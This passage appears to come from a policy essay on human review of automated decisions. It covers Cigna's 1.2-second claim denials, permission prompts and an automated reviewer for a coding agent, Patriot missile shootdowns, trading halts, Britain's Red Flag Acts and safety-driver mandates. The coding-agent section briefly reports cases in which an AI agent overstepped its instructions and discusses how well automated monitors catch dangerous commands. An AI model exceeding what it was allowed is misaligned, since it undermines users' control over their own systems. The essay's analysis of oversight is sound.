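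The formula gives a long-run average, so waits would be shorter in an office that starts each morning with an empty queue. Sharing a queue also shortens waits. When 36 cases arrive an hour, two reviewers who share one queue decide each case about 16 minutes after it arrives, on average, compared with 30 minutes if each has a separate queue with 18 arrivals an hour.

The easiest way to shorten a queue is to spend less time on each case. If 19 cases arrive every hour and the reviewer cuts her time per case from three minutes to two, she can clear 30 an hour, and the mean time from arrival to decision falls from an hour to under six minutes. Her manager will notice that improvement immediately, but nobody will notice if she catches fewer errors unless someone tests her.

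### 1.2 seconds a claim

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, cut its doctors' time per case so much that they could not have read the files, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the test or treatment on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays if they match, but one of its doctors has to sign the denial if they don't. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

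At that average, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 60 doctors reviewing full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have required hiring many more doctors.

Actually reviewing claims had also limited how many Cigna refused. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it. Paying for inexpensive tests was therefore cheaper, they said. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Spending a few hundred dollars to save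 $135 would have lost money, but a PxDx denial cost almost nothing, so Cigna added the test.

Cigna replied that ProPublica had badly misrepresented a simple process. It said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically paid 94% of the claims involved, and reviewed them after treatment, so no patient went without care. Doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code or appeal. Cigna also said that the system only matched codes and used no AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* also reports Cigna's statement that a physician individually reviews mismatched claims, in groups of no more than 50.

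If that 94% also held in early 2022, the system paid about 4.7 million claims in those two months without making anyone wait for a doctor, which is a benefit of automation. Some of the refused tests may also have been unnecessary. But Cigna did not explain in its reply how a doctor could individually review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

Appeals corrected some mistakes, but slowly. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that found a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

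In May 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents, and two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations, ProPublica reported. Patients sued that July. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of the case proceed. Cigna had promised in its insurance plans that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge held that Cigna breaks that promise if an algorithm makes the decision and a director "pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

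At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the order did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. It also partly favoured Cigna. The judge found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six patients. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the legal claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the patients to amend them. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August, lawyers were still questioning witnesses and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027.

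### Asking permission for every command

Programmers who supervise AI agents can fall into the same habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

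Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve most of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, which makes the approval rate for commands look more suspicious. Users evidently read some requests, but a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of command prompts in a day.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous permission prompts by hiring 1,053 people for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer.

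People refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but someone would have had to answer every prompt.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. In an earlier test, the automated reviewer did worse, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the automated reviewer might be less safe for someone who carefully checks every action.

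By June 2026, almost half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. For these users, the alternative to automated review was very little review.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode. Business customers who adopted Anthropic's version completed about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have adopted it first. Part of the attraction is that an agent can work overnight without waiting for an answer. Control returns to the user if the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still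 advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A minute to decide whether to fire

An air defence crew cannot put off a decision until morning, as a programmer supervising an AI agent can. The American Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly.

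During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The first was a British Tornado, which the system mistook for a missile that homes in on radar. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe identification equipment had contributed to the shootdown.

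The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had little other information to check it against. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that poor communication links could leave a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield.

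After that accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby to give people a second look before a launch. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

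The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

Automation had worked well against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot engaged all nine aimed at the areas it was defending, and that none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even rare false alarms could kill friendly crews. The board recommended better identification equipment and more control for operators.

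Hawley doubts that more human control would help without much better training. He quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, which might have been enough if they had practised doubting the system and had a second source of information. Against a real ballistic missile, a commander has to use judgement earlier, in deciding when to switch on the automatic mode.

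### Pauses that stop the whole market

Stock trading leaves less time for human review than air defence does. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, and lost over $460 million. Checking each trade for three minutes would have taken 200,000 hours in total. People could still have prevented the loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them.

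Stock exchanges avoid this delay by letting computers trade without human approval and halting all trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3.25 p.m. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

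Even a very short pause may help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in a major share-index futures contract for five seconds. Staff of the two American market regulators reported that selling pressure eased during the pause, more buyers appeared, and the price soon began to recover. But some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes, and nobody knows how quickly the contract's price would have recovered without the pause.

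A badly designed halt can do harm. In January 2016 China began pausing trading for 15 minutes whenever its main share index fell 5%, and closing the market for the day if it fell 7%. The closure rule ended trading early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market closed, which would mean the rule had deepened the falls it was supposed to stop.

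### When waiting helps

A trading halt gives people time to look for a fault or place new orders, but a file in a reviewer's queue usually just waits. An hour in the queue adds nothing to the three minutes of scrutiny the file eventually gets, unless new information arrives or someone uses the time to object. A week's warning that the bank intends to refuse the loan could help the applicant more than a week's silent delay, because he could send proof that a recorded debt isn't his.

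The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution says that human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if a person can seek a remedy only after suffering the effects of a decision. Palmer quotes this as an example of outdated thinking, but van Terheyden's seven months support the resolution.

Slower processing can also limit how many wrong decisions a fault causes before anyone discovers it. Suppose a fault makes 2% of decisions wrong and takes 30 days to discover, perhaps because victims first have to receive a letter and complain. At 10,000 decisions a day it causes 6,000 errors, and at 1,000 a day it causes 600. A human check would have limited Robodebt in the same way. The benefit disappears if staff discover the fault only after a fixed number of complaints, because slower processing then also delays the discovery.

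### What more reviewers can fix

Hiring more reviewers lets an organisation handle more cases and shortens the queue. Cigna could have paid for 60 more doctors, or saved much of their time by having people review only the doubtful cases. But extra staff cannot make a single decision faster than a person can read and think, so more officers would not have given the Patriot crew longer than the minute it had.

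A review requirement can also delay the adoption of a technology, and people who compare such requirements to the red-flag law emphasise this delay. A bank might decide that new software isn't worth buying if it must employ 84 people to check it. Suppose its staff make 1,000 errors a day without the software, and the software would make 500 by itself. Each year of delay then leads to 125,000 avoidable errors over 250 working days, which measures of the review queue don't count. If the software has an undiscovered fault that would make it produce 2,000 errors a day instead of 500, a year's delay prevents 250,000 errors.

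## The red-flag laws for road vehicles

Palmer's essay *The red flag for AI?* takes its title from a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. The law held these vehicles to walking pace, but historians disagree about whether it set British car makers back. People who compare human review with this law usually mean that a nervous Parliament slowed down a new machine and that Britain then fell behind other countries in making cars. The person with the flag also did a different job from a loan officer who reviews AI recommendations.

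### Four Acts in 35 years

In these laws a "locomotive" is any road vehicle that moves under its own power. In the 1860s that nearly always meant a traction engine, a heavy steam engine that pulled wagons or powered farm machinery. The *Locomotive Act 1861* required at least two people to drive or conduct each locomotive, in practice a driver and a stoker to feed the fire. If it pulled more than two wagons, another person had to look after them.

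The Locomotives Act 1865, often called the Red Flag Act, added a third person to the basic crew and cut the speed limits by more than half. While the engine was moving, one of the three had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and drivers of horses, signal the engine driver to stop when necessary, and help horses past. The Act also banned the driver from sounding the whistle for any purpose because the noise might frighten horses, so a person had to give the warning.

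The Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878 removed the requirement for a red flag and let the person walking in front be closer to the engine, at least 20 yards ahead. It also let counties ban engines from the roads for up to eight consecutive hours a day, and charge up to £10 a year for a licence unless the engine was used only for farm work.

vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* gives the opening of the law that freed the motor car. It exempted "light locomotives", vehicles weighing less than three tons unladen, from the earlier restrictions. Heavier engines kept their walker until Parliament replaced that rule in 1898.

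| Act | Minimum crew | Person in front | Speed limit in miles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | Two | None | 10 in the country, 5 in towns |
| 1865 | Three | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | 4 in the country, 2 in towns |
| 1878 | Three | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag | 4 in the country, 2 in towns |
| 1896, for vehicles under three tons | None | None | 14, or less where authorities set a lower limit |

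National law stopped requiring the flag in England in 1878, though many accounts say it lasted until 1896. The 1878 Act did not apply to Scotland or Ireland, and Scotland had its own amending Act that year.

Some English counties used their power to make byelaws regulating engines to bring the flag back, though they may have exceeded that power. West Sussex wanted two flags, one in front of the engine and one behind. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) reports that Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz engines, obeyed such a rule with a pencil. Nobody had specified how big the flag must be, so he attached a one-inch strip of red ribbon to the pencil and gave it to his small son to carry. This infuriated the police.

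### What Parliament feared in 1865

According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, MPs were considering engines up to nine feet wide and weighing up to 14 tons, when some lanes were only 12 or 14 feet across, so a carriage that met one there could not get past. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, called the engines "formidable affairs in narrow lanes" and said that there had been fatal accidents, though he did not say how many. Another MP worried about weak country bridges, and several argued about horses. J. W. Henley thought that high-bred horses had the pluck to keep going when they met an engine but that low-bred ones would take fright.

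Others thought the danger exaggerated. Wykeham Martin had a certificate from the authorities in Rochester saying that engines had used the narrow streets there for seven years without an accident. In the House of Lords, the Earl of Caithness said he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groat's without frightening any horses, although he had frightened many people. He blamed the carters, who seized their horses' heads and shook them when they saw an engine coming. These were anecdotes from people who liked engines, but Grey's side offered no count of accidents either. It is therefore hard to judge from the debates how large the risk was.

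MPs then had to decide how far ahead the walker should be. One wanted 100 yards, so that a fast carriage would have time to stop. Sir John Shelley replied that at 100 yards the man might as well be in the next parish. Sir Edward Dering doubted that anyone could fix the distance in advance, because a straight country road needed a longer one than a winding lane. The committee voted by 90 to 32 to replace a minimum of 60 yards with a maximum of 60, but the final Act restored the minimum. The flag also seems to have been a late addition. No one mentioned it in the Commons debate on the walker, and when the Bill reached the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon described a man who would signal with his hand.

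Acton Ayrton, an MP for part of London, objected to the speed limit. He said that slower engines would obstruct other traffic more, and that in London ten miles an hour might be better than two. An engine takes 30 minutes to travel a mile of street at two miles an hour and six minutes at ten, so it would be in the way for five times as long at the lower speed. The limit therefore worsened obstruction, one of the harms MPs wanted to prevent, though a faster engine gives a frightened horse and its rider less time to get clear. Ayrton also wanted special rules to protect London's traffic from the engines, so he was not objecting as their supporter.

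An MP named Warner suggested that the public's real security was making owners pay for accidents. Grey added a clause that kept injured people's right to sue. The 1865 Act therefore combined a compulsory safeguard with liability.

### Who asked for the law

Some writers say that railway companies and the owners of horse-drawn coaches lobbied for the 1865 Act to protect their trade, but this is disputed, and the parliamentary record suggests otherwise. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, repeats the claim, but its source is a 2015 newspaper column.

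Hansard lists the three MPs who brought in the Bill to regulate locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". Two of them, Dering and Sir John Hay, defended engines in the committee debate. They wanted to remove a power in the 1861 Act that let the Home Secretary restrict engines wherever local authorities complained. As Home Secretary, Grey had generally used it to allow engines only at night, from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning.

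In Hansard's report of the Lords debate, the Earl of Hardwicke said that such orders had almost ended a valuable way of hauling loads. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, said he would have to give the engines up if he could move them only at night, because getting them into the fields in the dark was so hard.

The Bill abolished the Home Secretary's power and gave towns some control instead. It also raised the size and weight above which an engine needed special permission, from seven feet and 12 tons to nine feet and 14 tons. In return, the owners accepted lower speeds and a person walking ahead of each engine. Some opponents thought the Bill far too generous to the owners. In Hansard's report of the final Commons debate, Greenwood, an MP, asked the House to reject it because he believed the roads could not stand the wear. Carnarvon complained that it removed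 some of the most valuable safeguards in the existing law.

Public debates can't rule out private lobbying, and the railways had a motive. But it would be odd for the engines' competitors to have asked for a law that helped farmers use bigger engines in daylight. The story may really be about the 1830s, when steam coaches carried passengers and competed directly with horses. In 1877 an MP recalled that the trustees of a road near Glasgow had opposed a steam coach by first raising the tolls and then covering the road with broken stone. The stone shattered the wheels every day, and the owners replaced them every night, until the boiler burst and killed the passengers.

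### How the walker lost his flag

The 1865 Act was temporary, and MPs could reconsider it each time it was due to expire, but Parliament kept renewing it for decades.

In 1873 an MP proposed relaxing the law, and Hansard records another MP, Gregory, replying that the existing restrictions were necessary to protect the public. A select committee took evidence the same year. Colonel Chaplin told the Commons in 1877 that even the witnesses who opposed the engines had admitted that horses soon got used to them. According to Hansard, he called the flag a useless precaution and said the committee had heard that the flag itself frightened horses.

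One MP who opposed him replied, fairly, that he believed 12 of the committee's 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting engines. Another MP defended the flag, though he conceded that it had often become a coloured rag on a little stick. He thought Chaplin's proposed substitute was even worse. The walker would have worn a red hatband with the word "Locomotive" on it in white letters.

By 1878 the government also wanted the flag gone. According to Hansard, the minister in charge, George Sclater-Booth, said it did "more harm than good". Colonel Beaumont proposed to drop the third crew member as well, whose duty, he said, appeared to be to frighten the horses first and assist them afterwards. On country roads where everyone knew the engine, Beaumont thought employing such a man "little more than a solemn farce", because the man would probably be riding on the engine anyway. Sir Baldwin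 Leighton had similarly predicted in 1865 that a man who did not have to walk ahead would spend his time talking to the man on the engine.

Beaumont's alternative resembled review by exception. An engine would normally have a crew of two, and local authorities could order a third person where the road was dangerous. Sclater-Booth answered that it was almost impossible to say when one would be required, and that no local body was in a position to decide. So Parliament kept a walker for every engine on every road. Anyone who wants people to review only some AI decisions also has to say who will choose those decisions and by what rule.

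### Motor cars under a law for steam engines

The 1865 Act applied to vehicles "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". This wording covered the petrol cars that Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler developed in Germany in the 1880s, though nobody in the debates had been thinking of such cars.

In 1895 John Henry Knight built a two-seat petrol car that weighed a little under five hundredweight (about 250 kilograms). The law required it to have a crew of three, the same as the heaviest engines allowed without special permission, which weighed more than 50 times as much. That October the police stopped the car in Farnham, and the magistrates fined Knight and his assistant for using a locomotive without a licence. Years later Knight wrote that the magistrates had also fined him for having no red flag. He may have misremembered, or a local byelaw may have required one.

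In January 1896 Walter Arnold drove a Benz through Paddock Wood in Kent at about eight miles an hour, four times the limit for a village. A policeman on a bicycle chased him. The court fined him a shilling plus costs for speeding, and convicted him of having fewer than three people in charge of the car. The speed limit and the crew requirement had both outlasted the national flag rule.

Enforcement varied, however. In July 1895 Evelyn Ellis drove a French car from Southampton to Malvern, in what may have been Britain's first long car journey, and the police left him alone. He kept driving around England, hoping to be prosecuted, but nobody prosecuted him. An enthusiast therefore risked a small fine at most. Manufacturers had a harder task, because they had to sell cars to people who would break the law whenever they drove at a useful speed.

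When Parliament removed the old rules for light vehicles in 1896, it also wrote a new one. According to Hansard, one speaker wanted a limit of 14 miles an hour because policemen judged "furious driving", which was already illegal, largely by how hard the horse was working. A car gave no such sign of its speed, so the police needed a fixed limit.

### Did the law hold back British car makers?

Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, argues that the restrictions "markedly reduced" the incentive to invent in Britain until 1896. Parliament changed the law quickly once people campaigned against it. In Foreman-Peck's view, the earlier lack of complaint was partly an effect of the law, and not simply a sign that it had troubled few people. Entrepreneurs rarely plan for a market that the law has almost closed unless they can already see customers in it,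 and by the time they can, foreign firms are ahead.

Other historians consider the Act unimportant. Britain had good steam technology and cheap coal, which gave engineers less reason to work on petrol engines. Large engineering firms mostly stayed out of early car making. Above all, British makers cared about traditional engineering and technical quality, and gave too little attention to production methods and what buyers wanted.

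Foreman-Peck also counts the firms that began making cars between 1895 and 1904: 334 in Britain, 322 in France, 94 in Germany and 630 in the United States. Britain had no lasting shortage of people willing to start car firms. Germany, where the modern car began, had far fewer new firms, so a country without Britain's law could still produce few car makers. Foreman-Peck notes that the German authorities thought their railways provided enough transport.

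The count can't settle the dispute about the law. More than eight of the ten years fall after the 1896 Act took effect, so most of the British firms probably never worked under the old rules. The count also covers firms rather than cars, so a workshop that built three cars counts as much as a factory that built thousands. France made about 16,900 cars in 1904, but the count gives no British figure for comparison. It also doesn't show how many of the firms would have started sooner if they had been allowed to drive what they made.

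The timing is ambiguous too. The number of new British firms making petrol cars peaked at 92 in 1901, the same year that the French and German numbers peaked. The law could have held back demand in Britain, but better engines are a simpler explanation for the peak in all three countries. In the French road races that Foreman-Peck tabulates, the average speed rose from 11.8 miles an hour in June 1895 to 30.8 in March 1900.

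The two explanations partly concern different periods. Engineering habits don't explain why a British buyer in 1894 could not legally drive a car faster than he could walk, and the law ended in 1896, so it can't directly explain poor production methods ten years later. The law probably delayed British car making, but by much less than the 30 years some critics claim. Petrol cars didn't exist until the mid-1880s, so it could have held them back for only about ten years. It might also have discouraged light steam carriages before that. In 1877 an MP hoped to see them soon, carrying passengers at nine or ten miles an hour. But Foreman-Peck dates practical light steam cars to the arrival of liquid fuel near the end of the century.

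### Where the comparison with AI holds

The 2026 law review note uses the Red Flag Act to criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill did not require a person to approve each decision, so the note's lesson is about regulating new technology in general, whereas Palmer uses the comparison to argue against human checks. The note says only that the Act "may be" an example of a rule that did more harm than it prevented. It reports that commentators blame the Act for Britain losing its lead in cars, but does not try to prove this.

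The red-flag laws most resemble AI review in their effect on speed. If a machine can travel at *v* miles an hour and the law holds it to four, every journey takes *v*/4 times as long as it needs to. That is two and a half times as long for an engine capable of ten miles an hour, the legal limit in 1861, about three times for the cars in the French race of 1895, and nearly eight for those of 1900. Under the same four-mile-an-hour limit, the relative delay grew each year as the machines improved. Similarly, a reviewer who takes three minutes per file slows the process by a larger factor as the software gets faster.

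Dropping the flag in 1878 did not let engines in England travel any faster, because a person still had to walk in front and the speed limit was still four miles an hour. At that speed, the 60-mile drive that motorists made from London to Brighton to celebrate the 1896 Act would have taken 15 hours, compared with a little over four at the new limit. Removing the part of a safeguard that people find ridiculous may leave in place the part that causes the delay.

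A law on "automated" decisions also shares the British Act's broad wording. MPs wrote the Act's rule for 14-ton engines in narrow lanes, but it later covered Knight's small car. Vermont's 1894 law was more specific. It required a person "of mature age" to go at least an eighth of a mile ahead of any steam-driven vehicle except a road roller, with a red light at night. The law, which Vermont repealed after two years, seems not to have covered petrol cars. Unless legislators revise it, a law on "automated" decisions applies to both a crude formula and a far more accurate successor.

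By 1878, Beaumont expected to find the man who was supposed to walk ahead of the engine riding on it instead. This lapse also resembles the approval fatigue of people who supervise AI agents.

### Where it breaks down

The walker warned other people and could signal the engine to stop, but he never judged the driver's decisions. His role is closest to what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. The driver, who chose the route, the speed and when to brake, was also human. A needless stop delayed the engine by a minute, whereas a loan officer who needlessly overrides an AI recommendation adds an error. The Red Flag Act therefore provides no evidence about whether people correct a machine's judgement or make it worse, or about how often they override it wrongly.

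The man with the flag protected strangers on the road, whereas a loan officer's review is partly for the applicant, who may want a hearing. Riders in 1865 did not want a hearing from the flagman. Someone who defends human review because it gives applicants a hearing can therefore accept everything the critics say about the Locomotive Acts.

The law required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle for the whole of every journey, whereas lawmakers can limit mandatory human review to certain decisions, as California does with health-insurance denials. A fairer comparison for such a rule would be requiring a walker only in narrow lanes, which is roughly what Beaumont proposed.

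A lender can shorten the queue for human review by hiring more loan officers, but a second walker would not have made an engine any faster. The red-flag laws are therefore a better comparison for a coding agent that stops for permission before every command than for loan applications.

The walker also became less necessary as horses grew used to engines. Human reviewers of AI may similarly become unnecessary if systems make few enough errors, but people merely getting used to the errors would not be enough.

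In 1896 Parliament finally exempted vehicles under three tons. It could set the limit by weight because weight is easy to measure and obviously related to the damage a vehicle can do to roads and people. AI has no comparable measure. S.B. 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. But according to the law review note, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used about 3% of that many calculations and still beat leading models from a few months earlier on a general test of ability.

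## Safety drivers, lift operators and other staffing rules

A safety driver sits in a self-driving vehicle and takes over if something goes wrong. The job is the closest modern equivalent to that of the man who walked ahead of a traction engine. Safety drivers are on the loop, as the Uber operator in Tempe was. Robotaxis already carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so most attempts to require safety drivers concern heavy trucks.

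### Bills to keep a driver in the truck

California's legislature passed AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, each of which would have required a trained person in any self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, said AB 2286 would preserve "hundreds of thousands of good-paying union jobs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, arguing that existing agencies were better placed to oversee safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future* (2026), an opinion piece against such mandates.

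The two vetoes did not put driverless trucks on Californian roads. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that state rules already barred self-driving vehicles of that weight, while driverless trucking advanced in Texas. The vetoes left the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) free to lift the ban on its own terms.

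California's April 2026 rules require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Heavy trucks must cover 500,000 miles in each test phase, ten times the figure for cars. According to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, 100,000 of the truck miles must be in California.

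American trucks are involved in roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A truck driven no better than average would therefore have less than a 1% chance of a fatal crash in 500,000 miles. A test of that length can reveal a bad system, but it is too short to show that a system kills fewer people than human drivers do.

Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that by August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with permits to test heavy autonomous trucks in the state. That month Teamsters California (2026) sued the California DMV, saying it had circumvented its legal duties and exposed the public to danger. Bonk (2026) reports in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* that the union also says the state's rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of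 work.

Colorado's legislature has also passed two mandates, in 2025 and 2026, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed both. The later bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), would have required a person with a commercial licence to ride in the vehicle, monitor its driving and intervene when necessary, and to sit in the driver's seat if the load was hazardous. Fines would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence, reaching $512,000 for the tenth.

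The mandate in the 2026 bill would have expired in September 2031, and the chief of the state patrol would have had to report beforehand on whether to keep it. That is better than a permanent rule, but the report would have been hard to write because, with driverless trucks banned in Colorado, the patrol would have had none in the state to compare with the supervised ones. The patrol and the state's transport department also testified against the bill, according to a committee record (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

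The bill passed the House 59 to 4 and the Senate 27 to 8, well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the session had ended by the time Polis vetoed it on 28 May. He said the bill would keep out technology that could make roads safer, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Polis and Newsom both leave office in January 2027, so their vetoes may not predict what happens to the next bill. *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (Doerfler, 2026) reports that in December, as Waymo's robotaxis were expanding in Denver, lawmakers were looking at how to ticket a driverless car and how to help disabled riders board one.

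Alaska's HB 217 was broader. Greenhut (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to AK House Bill 217*, called it one of the most expansive bans proposed in the United States because it would have stopped driverless robotaxis as well as trucks. An earlier committee text from the Alaska Legislature would have required a "human safety operator" able to intervene or shut the system off, and would have presumed that person liable in a crash. That presumption would create a moral crumple zone by statute, since the operator would answer for software she had no part in designing.

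### What Congress has proposed

A House bill would require a driver in far fewer trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. Despite the title, only a House committee has approved it, by 62 to 2 in May 2026. The bill would require a person on board any self-driving commercial vehicle that carries hazardous materials or mainly children, and a driver at the wheel of any "Level 3" truck, which drives itself but may ask a human to take over. For other trucks, the manufacturer would have to show in a safety case that the vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one.

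The bill also counts time spent monitoring a self-driving truck as driving time. American truckers may drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten hours off, so a truck with one monitor could move for no more than 11 hours in every 21. A truck without a monitor would need to stop only for fuel, loading or maintenance, and could cover almost twice the distance. Requiring a monitor in every truck would give up most of that gain.

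The SELF DRIVE Act, which covers cars and trucks, contains no general requirement for a human driver. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 to 11 in February 2026. According to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All*, manufacturers would certify their own safety cases and could start operating unless the federal regulator objected. Companion legislation would let a company exempt up to 90,000 vehicles from safety standards written for human drivers, up from 2,500. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would allow each system to operate only in conditions its maker had defined as safe.

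| Proposal | Who would have to be on board | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 and AB 2286 | A trained operator, in vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |
| Colorado HB 25-1122 and HB 26-1286 | A commercial driver, in most commercial vehicles | Vetoed in May 2025 and May 2026 |
| Alaska HB 217 | A safety operator, in commercial vehicles including robotaxis | Passed the House; in the Senate in May 2026 |
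| BUILD America 250 Act | A person with hazardous loads or children; a driver in Level 3 trucks | Awaiting a vote of the full House in June 2026 |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Nobody in general | Passed a subcommittee in February 2026 |

LegiPlex's *Alaska House Bill HB217* shows no final Senate vote. If senators didn't hold one before the session ended, the bill lapsed when that legislature ended.

Meanwhile, the federal government is writing rules for driverless vehicles. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the transport department's September 2026 strategy includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and cross-state freight corridors. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that the road safety regulator proposed in October dropping manual controls that a driverless vehicle doesn't need.

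### Waymo's safety record

Opponents of driver mandates rely heavily on data from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In a 2024 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. Reason reports that they found 80% fewer crashes causing any injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. Their 2025 paper in the same journal covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. By the end of 2025, Waymo's data covered 170 million miles, and the Washington Examiner reports reductions of 82% for injury crashes and 92% for serious ones.

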